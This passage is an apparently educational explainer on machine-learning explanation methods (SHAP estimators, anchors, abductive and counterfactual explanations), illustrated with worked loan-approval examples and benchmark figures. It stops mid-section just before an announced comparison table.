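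| an applicant with none of the three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| an applicant with only an income | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| an applicant with only savings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| an applicant with all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a random applicant | 11/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 | 5/8 |

The last row is the average of the answers for all eight possible applicants, four of whom appear above it. Each row is the correct answer to a different question. "Why was I approved when someone with only an income was not?" has a different answer from "Why was I approved when someone with only savings was not?" A SHAP value is therefore incomplete without its reference. Kumar and colleagues add that the usual reference, the model's average output, may be a poor comparison because no possible input may produce it. In this example the average is 3/8, but every applicant is either approved or not.

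### When features go together

The loan rule's features are independent, so marginal and conditional removal give the same shares. When features are dependent, the choice of removal method can change which feature gets the credit.

Suppose a lender's model predicts 1 (approve) for everyone with an income and 0 for everyone else. The records again include each applicant's district, which the model ignores. Everyone with an income lives in the north, and everyone without one lives in the south. Half of the applicants have an income, so the average prediction is 1/2. For an applicant with an income, SHAP divides 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 between income and district.

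Under marginal removal, keeping the district and redrawing the income leaves the approval rate at 1/2. The district adds nothing to any group of features, so income gets 1/2 and the district gets 0. Under conditional removal, the redrawn income must match the district "north", so the approval rate is 1. Whichever feature is added first gets the full 1/2 and the other gets 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/4.

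*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to argue that conditional removal is a mistake. The guarantee that a useless feature gets no credit applies to v, and conditional removal produces a v that depends on the district even though the model does not. The paper also makes a causal argument for marginal removal. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, so to learn what one input does we should set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, which is what marginal removal does. Typing "north" into the form does not change a person's income, although observing that they live in the north tells us something about it.

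This position is called "true to the model". The opposing position, "true to the data", bases a feature's attribution on the information it carries. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and others, who want audits to detect indirect influence, as when a lender's model uses area as a stand-in for race. If the model doesn't use race as an input, marginal removal gives race an attribution of zero, but conditional removal can give it a nonzero one because race helps to predict area.

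Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional removal, but they assumed independent features to make the calculation practical, which turned it into marginal removal. Janzing and colleagues think marginal removal was the right choice, and they warn against "improving" the approximation.

### What each choice costs

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditional removal requires the distribution of the removed features given every possible set of kept ones, which means 2^d distributions for d features. The analyst has to model these from the data, and errors in that model carry over into the explanation.

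Conditional removal also makes the shares depend on how many features we count. Suppose we add the district, as an exact copy of income, to the full loan rule with independent facts. The decisions stay the same, but income's share falls from 0.458 to 0.219, and the district gets the same share. Their total is 0.438, slightly less than income had alone, while savings and the guarantor each rise from 0.083 to 0.094. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures just because one listed a redundant feature. One proposed remedy is to count only some orders of arrival, such as those in which causes come before their effects, but then the result depends on how much the auditor knows about causes.

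Marginal removal has the off-distribution problem. We can see both difficulties at once with the lender who accepted guarantors only from people with an income. Its six kinds of record, which we take as equally common, fit both the loan rule and a "guarantor rule" that approves anyone with a guarantor and anyone with both income and savings. Half of the records are approvals, so each explanation of our applicant divides 1/2:

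| Removal | Model | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | loan rule | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| marginal | guarantor rule | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| conditional | either | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Marginal removal distinguishes the two models, but only because it evaluates them on people with a guarantor and no income, whom the lender has never seen. Conditional removal never evaluates the models on such people, so it gives both the same explanation. That explanation gives the guarantor almost twice the share it gives income, even if the lender uses the loan rule, under which a guarantor alone gets nobody approved.

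Someone who controls the model can exploit marginal removal to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that Slack and others published in 2020, in which a model discriminates on real inputs but not on the unrealistic combinations of feature values that the explainer submits, so the SHAP values don't reveal the discrimination.

Marginal removal seems the better choice for attribution fidelity. A loan notice that must describe the factors "actually considered" should not list a district that the model does not use. However, the resulting attributions partly reflect the model's behaviour on inputs that may never occur. Conditional removal is more useful for an auditor worried about stand-ins, provided that nobody reads the result as a list of what the model uses.

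Some objections to SHAP apply even when the features are independent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a logically irrelevant feature can get a larger share than a relevant one. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that SHAP values are, in a precise sense, uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size.

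### Kernel SHAP

The exact formula needs v for every group of features, and a model with d features has 2^d groups. The loan rule has eight groups, a model with 30 features has about a billion, and one with 101 features has about 2.5 × 10³⁰. If v is an average over reference values, computing it for each group may also take many queries to the model.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, avoids the sum by turning it into a regression like LIME's. It fits a linear surrogate to v, with one coefficient per feature, and weights each group by

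π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full one, so the surrogate must be exactly right about both. With every group included, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

With three features, Kernel SHAP gives each of the six groups between the empty and full groups a weight of 1/3. On the loan rule, LIME with equal weights therefore differs from Kernel SHAP only in how it treats the empty and full groups. LIME's surrogate predicted an impossible −0.25 for the applicant with none of the features. Forcing that value to 0 and keeping the full group's value at 1 changes the coefficients from 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

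With more features, SHAP's weights are quite unlike LIME's. With ten features, a group of five has a weight of 0.0014, while groups of one and nine each have a weight of 0.1. In a group of one, the explainer has replaced nine of the ten features, and LIME's kernel would give almost no weight to an input so far from the original. SHAP explains a single prediction, but it is not local in the sense of staying near the original input.

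Kernel SHAP saves queries by fitting the regression to a random sample of the groups, drawn with probabilities proportional to these weights. Its attributions therefore vary from run to run.

### Sampling error

The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, draws random orders of arrival and averages each feature's contribution across them. In the loan example, the contribution of savings has a standard deviation of 0.093 across orders, so averaging over 100 orders gives a standard error of 0.009. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

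Paired sampling reduces the error by using each group together with its complement, the group of all the other features. If we draw 50 orders for the loan rule and also use each one backwards, the standard error for savings falls from 0.009 to 0.004 for the same number of orders. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) found that pairing cut the squared error of their regression method by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tried.

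Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explained why querying a group together with its complement reduces noise. Any v is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a group and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. Each feature belongs to exactly one of the two groups. The Shapley formula adds v of that group to the feature's share and subtracts v of the other with equal weight, so the even part cancels. Only the odd part affects the shares, and a pair of queries measures it directly as half the difference between the two outputs. Unpaired queries also include the even part, which adds noise to the estimate.

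Pairing doesn't always help, because it halves the number of independent draws. *Adalina* (2026) gives an exact condition under which pairing lowers the error of the estimators studied there.

Leverage SHAP, from Musco and Witter, changes the probability of drawing each group. Kernel SHAP favours very small and very large groups, a choice that Musco and Witter call heuristic. Regression theory supports drawing each row of data according to its leverage, a measure of how much the fit depends on it. Musco and Witter proved that a group's leverage here is 1/C(d, |S|), so the method picks a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random group of that size. The regression's error is guaranteed to be close to the best possible with a number of queries that grows only a little faster than the number of features. The guarantee for the shares themselves weakens as v becomes harder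 to fit with a straight sum.

They tested it on tree models, for which a special algorithm, TreeSHAP, can compute exact values quickly by using the structure of the trees. TreeSHAP needs the model's internals and is no help with a black box, but it supplies a correct answer to compare with. With ten evaluations of v per feature, the average squared errors, relative to the squared size of the exact values, were:

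| Dataset | Kernel SHAP, basic | Kernel SHAP, optimized | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Diabetes | 0.059 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

The optimized version, from the SHAP software library, already uses pairing and avoids drawing the same group twice. Those two techniques account for most of the improvement over the basic method, and leverage sampling then roughly halves the remaining error. A squared error of 0.014 still corresponds to an error of about 12% in the attributions. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes exact values for neural networks, also found Leverage SHAP more accurate than Kernel SHAP on these networks.

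### The estimators of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods replace the linear model with a surrogate that can represent interactions, then compute the surrogate's Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) fits polynomials and reports better estimates than Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling. Its weakness is that the number of terms grows quickly with the number of features.

OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, keeps only the odd terms. It draws paired groups, fits boosted decision trees to them to estimate which combinations of features matter, and runs a regression on the strongest combinations. In a test on eight models with about 100 evaluations per feature, it had the best average rank of eleven estimators. On a crime model with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP. Another estimator, which assumes no interactions among five or more features, did better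 than OddSHAP on a cancer model built from trees but did badly on a language model and an image model, where such interactions are strong.

All these methods decide how to sample before they see any outputs. ShapleyOG, from Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, chooses as it goes. It keeps a statistical model of v that also tracks its own uncertainty, and each time it queries the pair of groups that should reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values most. Rundel and colleagues compared it with six other estimators on 15 explanation tasks. These are some of their typical relative squared errors after 1,024 evaluations, in per cent:

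| Task (features) | Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP | OddSHAP | ShapleyOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review (14) | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Adult census (14) | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.0053 | 0.0018 |
| Credit (20) | 0.35 | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| Crime (101) | 3.4 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.074 |

ShapleyOG had the best average accuracy across the tasks at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with half as many evaluations. Other estimators were more accurate on a few small tasks, including the film reviews, where one based on boosted trees reached 0.18. Kernel SHAP ran without paired sampling, so the table makes the other methods look better by comparison.

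ShapleyOG takes about a quarter of an hour to choose the groups for the larger tasks at 8,192 evaluations, whereas its predecessor, ShaplEIG, could take up to 23 hours for 2,048 evaluations. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner if a query takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG is faster from about a tenth of a second per query.

### What more computation can and cannot settle

Repeated runs differ less when they use more evaluations. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes ways to estimate the remaining sampling error in each share by resampling the groups already drawn. As with LIME, two features with equal shares will still swap ranks at random between runs.

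The reference applicants are usually a sample too, and the resulting error is easier to miss. In the loan example, income's share is 0, 2/3 or 1 depending on the person with whom we compare the applicant. With 50 random reference applicants, the standard error of income's share is 0.066 even if we evaluate every group. Software that draws the 50 once and reuses them gives the same answer on every run, so the explanation looks stable despite this error. A larger reference sample reduces the error.

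Researchers still have to choose the population to draw from, the kind of removal, and the list of features, however many samples they take. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that asks researchers to report choices like these along with their attributions. These choices can matter far more than the errors in the tables above. Even the exact attributions for our applicant depend on the comparison population. If the lender compares the applicant only with people it refused, income gets 0.73 and savings and the guarantor get 0.13 each. If it compares the applicant only with people it approved, all three get 0.

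## Anchors and logically sufficient reasons

An anchor is an if-then rule that almost guarantees the model's output, such as "if an applicant has income and savings, the model approves". LIME and SHAP give each feature a number, and those numbers didn't show that savings and a guarantor were alternatives. Readers also can't tell which other inputs such numbers apply to, a problem that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) raised in *Anchors*, including about their own LIME. In "This movie is not bad", "not" gets a positive weight, and a reader may wrongly expect it to have the same effect in other reviews. The anchor for that sentence is the pair "not" and "bad", and it applies only to reviews that contain both.

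### Precision and coverage

An anchor is a rule that must be true of the input it explains. Its precision is the probability that the model's output stays the same when the features in the rule keep their values and the explainer redraws the rest. Its coverage is the probability that the rule applies to a random input from the reference distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach it.

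These are the possible rules for the applicant with income, savings and a guarantor:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 3/8 | 1 |
| income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| savings | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| guarantor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| savings and guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| income and savings | 1 | 1/4 |
| income and guarantor | 1 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

Two rules tie for first place. Both are correct, but someone who sees only "income and savings" may conclude that they would have needed savings even with a guarantor. With a threshold of 0.7, the top rule would instead be "income", which covers twice as many people but is wrong for a quarter of them.

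Precision also depends on how the explainer redraws the other features. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the values in the rule and take the rest of the row from a real record. In the earlier example, the lender accepted guarantors only from people with an income, and the six kinds of record were equally common. Under the loan rule, this method gives "has a guarantor" a precision of 2/3. If the explainer drew only from the records of people with guarantors, the precision would be 1, and "has a guarantor" would pass as an anchor even though the model approves nobody without an income.

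### The search

The number of possible rules doubles with every feature, and the explainer can only estimate each rule's precision by sampling. The search therefore builds rules one condition at a time:

1. It starts from the empty rule and forms every rule with one condition.
2. It keeps the ten rules that seem most precise and extends each by one more condition. This is a beam search, and ten is the width of the beam.
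3. When it is confident that a rule's precision exceeds 0.95, it records the rule as a possible answer. It then drops any rule with no more coverage than the best answer so far, because extra conditions can only reduce coverage.
4. When no rules remain to extend, it returns the recorded rule with the widest coverage.

To avoid wasting queries on poor rules in step 2, the search treats the choice as a bandit problem, which is like finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each rule is a machine, and each play draws an altered input that satisfies the rule, queries the model, and scores 1 if the output is unchanged. The search keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly tests the rule with the highest estimated precision and whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops once that other rule could be better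 by at most 0.1. Most queries therefore go to rules whose precision is hard to tell apart. The version that finds the ten best rules works the same way.

In the loan example, the search easily selects "income" in the first round. In the second, the model's output matches the original prediction on every sample drawn under either "income and savings" or "income and guarantor". By a binomial calculation, 59 matches in a row give 95% confidence that a rule's precision exceeds 0.95, so both rules qualify. Their coverage is the same, so either sampling noise or the search order determines which one is reported, and the anchor can change between runs.

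### What readers did with anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted what a model would do on new cases and could answer "I don't know". Two tasks used tables, one about people's income and one about re-arrest after prison, and two used a model that answers questions about a picture. Each student saw LIME for one task of each kind and anchors for the other, so about 13 people stand behind each figure. These are the results after one explanation, in per cent:

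| Task | Correct, no explanation | Correct, LIME | Correct, anchor | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Re-arrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Picture 1 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Picture 2 | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

The "correct" columns count only the cases that students chose to answer. Anchors made students accurate and quick. They took 4 to 14 seconds per prediction with anchors, compared with 9 to 29 seconds with LIME. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

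But students with anchors answered far fewer questions. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the accuracy on them suggests that on the income task, students with LIME got about 61% of all questions right and 28% wrong, while students with anchors got 43% right and none wrong. LIME produced more right answers on all four tasks, with hardly any errors on re-arrest. Anchors are better if a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction. The small groups also make the figures noisy: LIME users' accuracy on re-arrest fell to 72.9% after a second explanation.

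Low coverage is the method's main weakness. On the re-arrest data, the average anchor for a neural network covered 1.1% of test cases. Anchors become long near a decision boundary, where almost any change flips the output. For one person whom a model gave a 57% chance of a high income, the anchor had nine conditions.

*A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that, for text, an idealized version of Anchors gives sensible answers for simple if-then models, except that it can omit a word that occurs too often in the document. This is probably because random replacement rarely removes every copy of the word, so the prediction usually stays the same even if the rule does not keep the word fixed. Günther and colleagues, whose proof about SHAP and unlimited decision trees was discussed earlier, show that anchors are also uninformative about such trees.

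### From "almost always" to "always"

An abductive explanation replaces the anchor's high probability with a proof. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define it as a set S of features that meets two conditions. For an input v and a model κ, the first is

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

Fixing the values of the features in S determines the output, whatever values the other features take. The second condition is that this no longer holds if any feature is removed from S. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that other researchers call these sets prime implicant explanations or sufficient reasons.

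Our applicant has two abductive explanations, income with savings and income with guarantor. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the output if they are free to vary. The applicant has two of these as well, income alone and savings with guarantor. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares a feature with every contrastive one, and vice versa, so a complete list of either kind determines the other. The complete list of abductive explanations also shows that income is sufficient with either savings or a guarantor, an "or" that LIME and SHAP did not show.

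A minimal set need not be the smallest, because one input can have abductive explanations of different sizes. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) makes this distinction. The guarantor rule approves anyone with a guarantor and anyone with both income and savings. Under this rule, our applicant has two abductive explanations, the guarantor alone and income together with savings. Both are minimal because neither contains an unnecessary feature, but the guarantor alone is smaller.

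The two loan rules give different abductive explanations, although they agree on all the records of the lender who accepted guarantors only from people with an income. As with marginal removal in SHAP, the difference comes from people with a guarantor and no income, who do not appear in that lender's records.

### Access and cost

Queries alone can rarely prove a claim about every input. If a model has 30 yes/no features and the explanation fixes five, about 34 million combinations remain, and any untested one could be an exception. The method therefore needs access to the model itself, which a customer who uses it through an API does not have. Software translates the tree or network into logical or numerical constraints, and a solver searches for an input that breaks the claim. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls such explanations "model-precise", in contrast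 to model-agnostic ones.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the standard algorithm for networks. It starts with all the features and tries to drop them one by one. Each time, a verifier, which is a program that proves claims about a whole region of inputs, checks whether the remaining features still suffice. If they do, the feature goes; otherwise it stays. For our applicant:

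1. Without income, savings and a guarantor do not suffice, so income stays.
2. Without savings, income and a guarantor suffice, so savings go.
3. Without the guarantor, income alone does not suffice, so the guarantor stays.

The answer is income with guarantor. If the algorithm tries the guarantor before savings, the answer is income with savings. A fixed order gives the same answer on every run, so the method is stable, but the choice between the two answers is still arbitrary.

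Testing features in parallel would save time, but *FAME* (2026) points out that the algorithm can't drop several features at once just because each is individually dispensable to the current set, though it can keep all those that prove indispensable. Under the loan rule, for example, our applicant can lose savings or the guarantor, but not both.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder than finding a minimal one. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) classifies the problem as Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general neural networks. Such problems involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply, and computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems. The task is easier for additive networks, which process each feature separately and add up the results, because the number of verifier calls grows only in proportion to the number of features.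 In practice, researchers often prove sufficiency only for inputs close to the one being explained.

Probabilistic abductive explanations relax the guarantee differently, requiring only that the output stay the same for a given share of the possible values, say 93%. At a threshold of 3/4, income alone would explain our applicant's approval. This resembles an anchor, except that the explainer calculates the probability from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

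Under this relaxation, fixing another feature can make an explanation worse. For example, the rule refuses an applicant who has an income but no savings or guarantor. With no features fixed, it refuses 5/8 of applicants, but with the income fixed, it refuses only 1/4. An algorithm that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop at a larger set than necessary.

### The logical objection to Shapley values

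Marques-Silva and Huang use abductive explanations to criticize SHAP. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. An irrelevant feature belongs to no contrastive explanation either. They object that even exact Shapley values, which have no sampling error, can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

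For example, a lender's model flags an application for manual checks if it arrived online and exactly one of three documents is missing. Whether the application arrived online and whether each document is missing are four independent facts, each with even odds. One applicant applies online with all three documents, so the model does not flag the application.

The only abductive explanation is the presence of all three documents. When they are all present, the model never flags an application, whether or not it was made online. If any of them is free to vary, the model might flag an online application. The channel is irrelevant because it is not part of the only abductive explanation.

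The Shapley values are calculated from v, the average output (1 for a flag) when some facts are fixed. If the channel is free, v is 3/16 with no documents fixed, 1/4 with one or two, and 0 with all three. Fixing the channel as "online" doubles each figure, so it adds 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. The Shapley formula weights these four amounts equally, so the channel's share is their average, 11/64, or 0.17. All the shares must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves −23/192, or −0.12, for each document. The channel therefore has the largest score in absolute terms, even though it is irrelevant.

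*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that an irrelevant feature can rank highest in this way for any number of yes/no features from four upwards.

The 0.17 is arithmetically correct and reflects that applying online raises the risk of a flag on average, although the documents outweighed it here. SHAP compares the applicant with other people, whereas an abductive explanation identifies what settles this applicant's case. Someone who sorted the features by absolute SHAP value and read the top one as the main reason would tell the applicant that the channel mattered most, even though changing it could not have affected the outcome. I would therefore be wary of SHAP rankings as a source of "principal reasons", even when the values are exact.

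SHAP's critics have responded to several objections, including that they chose a convenient definition of an explanation. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that SHAP would still fail if only the smallest sufficient sets counted as explanations, since a feature that belongs to no minimal set belongs to no smallest set. It also reports misleading rankings on publicly available classifiers, in response to the objection that the failures occur only with invented functions. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the failures to Lipschitz models, whose output can change only at a limited rate.

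### Corrected scores

A later paper by the critics, *The Explanation Game* (2025), attributes the flaws entirely to v, the average output, and keeps the Shapley formula that divides it. The new v is 1 if a group of features suffices for the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the flags example, only groups with all three documents suffice, so each document gets 1/3 and the channel gets 0. For the loan rule, income gets 2/3 and the other two facts get 1/6 each, the same shares SHAP gave when removing a fact meant setting it to "no".

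These scores assign zero to irrelevant features, but they no longer show that applying online raised the risk. Computing them also requires a test of sufficiency, which usually requires access to the model's internals. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the corrected versions of v are at least as hard to compute as the old one, though simple changes to the SHAP software achieve some of the desired properties.

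*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it, not by Shapley's formula. Income scores 1, and savings and the guarantor score 1/2 each.

### Revealing more features

Most users can't prove that a set of features is sufficient for a prediction whatever values the other features take. A weaker test is to give the model only the selected features, then reveal more of the original input and check whether the prediction stays the same. Often it changes. In one photograph, the patches that LIME selected were enough for an image model to recognize a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

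Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, prove that this cannot happen within a certain radius r, the number of extra features. Their method, MuS, first changes the model. It makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature with probability λ, and averages the outputs. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, a fraction λ, so no class probability moves by more than λ. The lead of the top class over the second therefore shrinks by at most 2λ per feature, and the prediction is safe up to

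r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities when the model sees only the selected features. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 1/8, r is 2.8, so any two extra features are safe. Even a perfectly confident model gets only four, out of 64 patches in the image experiments. A smaller λ raises the limit but hides more of the input, and accuracy falls, especially for the older ResNet50 network. The guarantees are also cautious: when Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the prediction, it often survived until they had revealed up to half the image. And the guarantee holds for the smoothed model, which is no help to somebody who wants to explain the original.

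*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) estimates a stability rate, the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. It does this only by querying the model, without modifying it. With 150 random additions, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true rate with 90% confidence, however many features the input has. If every addition in a sample of 22 leaves the prediction unchanged, we can be 90% confident that at most a tenth of all additions would change it, but some still could.

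The rate can differ between explanations that look alike. For one image, the researchers' blog, DebugML, reports a rate of 0.37 for LIME's selection and 0.76 for SHAP's when up to two patches are added. Across 2,000 images, with the top quarter of patches selected, LIME and SHAP had higher rates than gradient methods, but on a language model the methods were hard to tell apart. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the rate with little loss of accuracy.

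An explanation can have a high stability rate without being good. If hidden facts count as "no" in the loan rule, the rule gives a refusal when we reveal nothing about our applicant, and still does when we reveal any single fact. The empty explanation therefore has a perfect stability rate at radius 1, although it does not reproduce the original approval. Income alone scores 1/3, because revealing either of the other facts changes the refusal to an approval. Xue and colleagues therefore also check that the selected features give the original prediction, and the stability rate needs the same check.

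Two methods from 2026 instead certify that repeated runs select the same features. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proves that two independent, noisy scores keep their order with probability at least 1 − ε if their variances sum to at most ε times the squared gap between their averages. For LIME on the loan rule with 100 masks, the gap between income and savings is 0.5 and each standard error is 0.05. If we treat the errors as independent, income outranks savings in at least 98% of runs. The gap between savings and the guarantor is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their order.

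Such a tie matters only if the cut-off falls between the tied features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) tested LIME on 50 cases from a customer churn dataset. It certified the top four features as separate from the rest in about 30% of cases, and the top six in about 60%.

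## Counterfactual explanations and the legal right to an explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led the model to a different output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses a loan to somebody who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Such a statement could help people understand the decision, contest it, or find out what to change before they apply again.

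Counterfactuals are closely related to the contrastive explanations in the previous section. With yes/no features, a counterfactual with no unnecessary changes flips exactly the features in one contrastive explanation.

### Finding the smallest change

The method searches for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the original x and gets a chosen output y′ from the model f. Wachter and colleagues write this as

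min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes missing the target, λ sets the size of that penalty, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The explainer starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

Suppose a lender's score is income in thousands of pounds divided by 90, and it approves scores of at least 0.5. The applicant earns £30,000, and a change of £10,000 counts as a distance of 1. For λ up to 27, the search returns the applicant's current income. For larger λ, it returns 45 − 405/λ thousand pounds, which is £40,950 for λ = 100 and about £44,960 for λ = 10,000. The result approaches £45,000 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the explainer has to round up and check the rounded figure with one more query.

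To compute d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), then adding up the results. The MAD is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median, so a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding absolute changes rather than their squares also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

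Wachter and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that needs the model's gradients as well as its outputs. Other methods need only the outputs. Growing spheres, for example, draws random points at increasing distances from the input until one gets the other decision. With yes/no features, a search can try changing each feature alone, then every pair, and so on. For 30 features, there are 30 single changes, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the search is quick only if changing a few features is enough.

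### Savings or a guarantor?

The loan rule refuses an applicant who has an income but no savings or guarantor. Three queries test the effect of changing each feature alone. Removing the income does not change the decision, but adding either savings or a guarantor leads to approval. The applicant therefore has two equally small counterfactuals.

A different distance can break the tie, but the recommended one fails here because it divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is zero for a yes/no question that more than half of all applicants answer the same way. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, use the standard deviation in such cases. If half of the applicants have savings and a tenth have a guarantor, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3. The distance is then 2 for adding savings and 3.3 for adding a guarantor, so the applicant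 is told about savings solely because of what other applicants have.

Wachter and colleagues run their search from several random starting points, which lets them offer the different solutions as a set. Ideally, our applicant would learn of both options. If the lender reports only one and breaks ties at random, the explanation can change between runs, as it can with anchors.

### True of the model, but possibly useless

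An explainer can check a counterfactual by querying the model once. If the model approves the application with savings added, then "with savings, you would have been approved" is true of that model, however complicated it is. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to be true of the model in this way.

Counterfactual explanations are narrow, however. A search over continuous features can miss a smaller change that would also alter the decision, and features that the counterfactual omits may still affect it. Our applicant's counterfactual omits income, although the rule requires an income for approval.

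A counterfactual can leave out a feature that the model uses, which is a serious omission when somebody suspects discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one Black student to get an average prediction, the exam score had to be 33.5 instead of 28 and the student had to be white, so the prediction depended on race. For white students, the same network's counterfactuals changed only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores race.

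A student can't act on a counterfactual that requires being white, and some of the other results were impossible. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but with a simple squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. With race restricted to 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students who had 3.7 and 2.7.

Limits on each feature prevent impossible values but not implausible combinations. The method treats features as independent, so it may raise someone's income without changing their job. Wachter and colleagues defend this by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. Their defense is reasonable if the aim is to check a decision for errors. But the independence assumption is a weakness for someone planning what to do next, because changing one fact about their life may change others that the model also uses.

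### After the model changes

Even sensible advice can fail if the lender retrains its model before the applicant has followed it. The lender in the earlier example accepted guarantors only from people with an income. Its first model has learned the guarantor rule, which approves anyone with a guarantor, so the lender tells an applicant with no income, savings or guarantor to find a guarantor. The applicant does so and reapplies, but by then a retrained model has learned the loan rule and rejects them, although both models fit all the lender's original records.

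Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often counterfactuals fail in this way. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, which covered breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit. They tested every counterfactual on 200 changed versions of its network. Some versions had a new random starting point, different training data or a different architecture, while others had only small random changes to the network's parameters. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked on 52% to 68% of the changed versions, depending on the dataset.

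The models had not changed much. Training on a resampled dataset, the most disruptive of the eight kinds of change, altered only 4.9% of decisions on test cases. But a search for the smallest change to the input stops at the decision boundary, so a slight shift of the boundary in the wrong direction can invalidate the counterfactual. If the boundary is equally likely to move either way, about half of the counterfactuals will fail, which is close to the 52% on the credit data.

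RobX, a method that Dutta and others published in 2022, moves the counterfactual away from the boundary:

1. It takes a candidate counterfactual and queries the model on many slightly altered copies, 1,000 in this benchmark.
2. It subtracts the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities from their average. An average of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a score of 0.75.
3. If the score is below a threshold, it moves the candidate towards a nearby training example that has the desired outcome and passes the test.

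RobX needs training data as well as queries. The table compares it with other methods on two of the datasets. "Survival" is the average share of changed models on which a counterfactual still works, and "distance" is the average change per feature, measured in MADs.

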